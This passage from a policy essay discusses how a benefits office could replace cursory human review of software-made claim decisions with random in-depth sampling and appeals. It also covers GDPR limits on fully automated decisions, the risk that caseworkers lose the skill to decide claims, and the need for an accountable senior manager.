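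The caseworker could then use the 480 minutes she now spends on 120 files more usefully, by examining 16 randomly chosen ones for half an hour each. Over 20 working days she would examine 320 files, which would contain about 16 wrong decisions at a 5% error rate. That might be enough to reveal a repeated fault. She could also hear appeals, with time to speak to claimants and the power to change the result. Nobody would check most of the other files, but claimants would lose little if she had rarely caught errors in four-minute reviews.

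The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions may rule this option out in the EU. The office would then have to make the review meaningful or have people decide the claims themselves.

Abolishing reviews could also leave an office without anyone who knows how to decide a claim. Mitchell and colleagues warn of organisations in which nobody understands the work well enough to oversee it, so some caseworkers should keep deciding claims without the software. A senior manager would need to answer for the system's error rate and have the budget and authority to reduce it. Otherwise, the office would remove the caseworker's burden without making anyone in control accountable.
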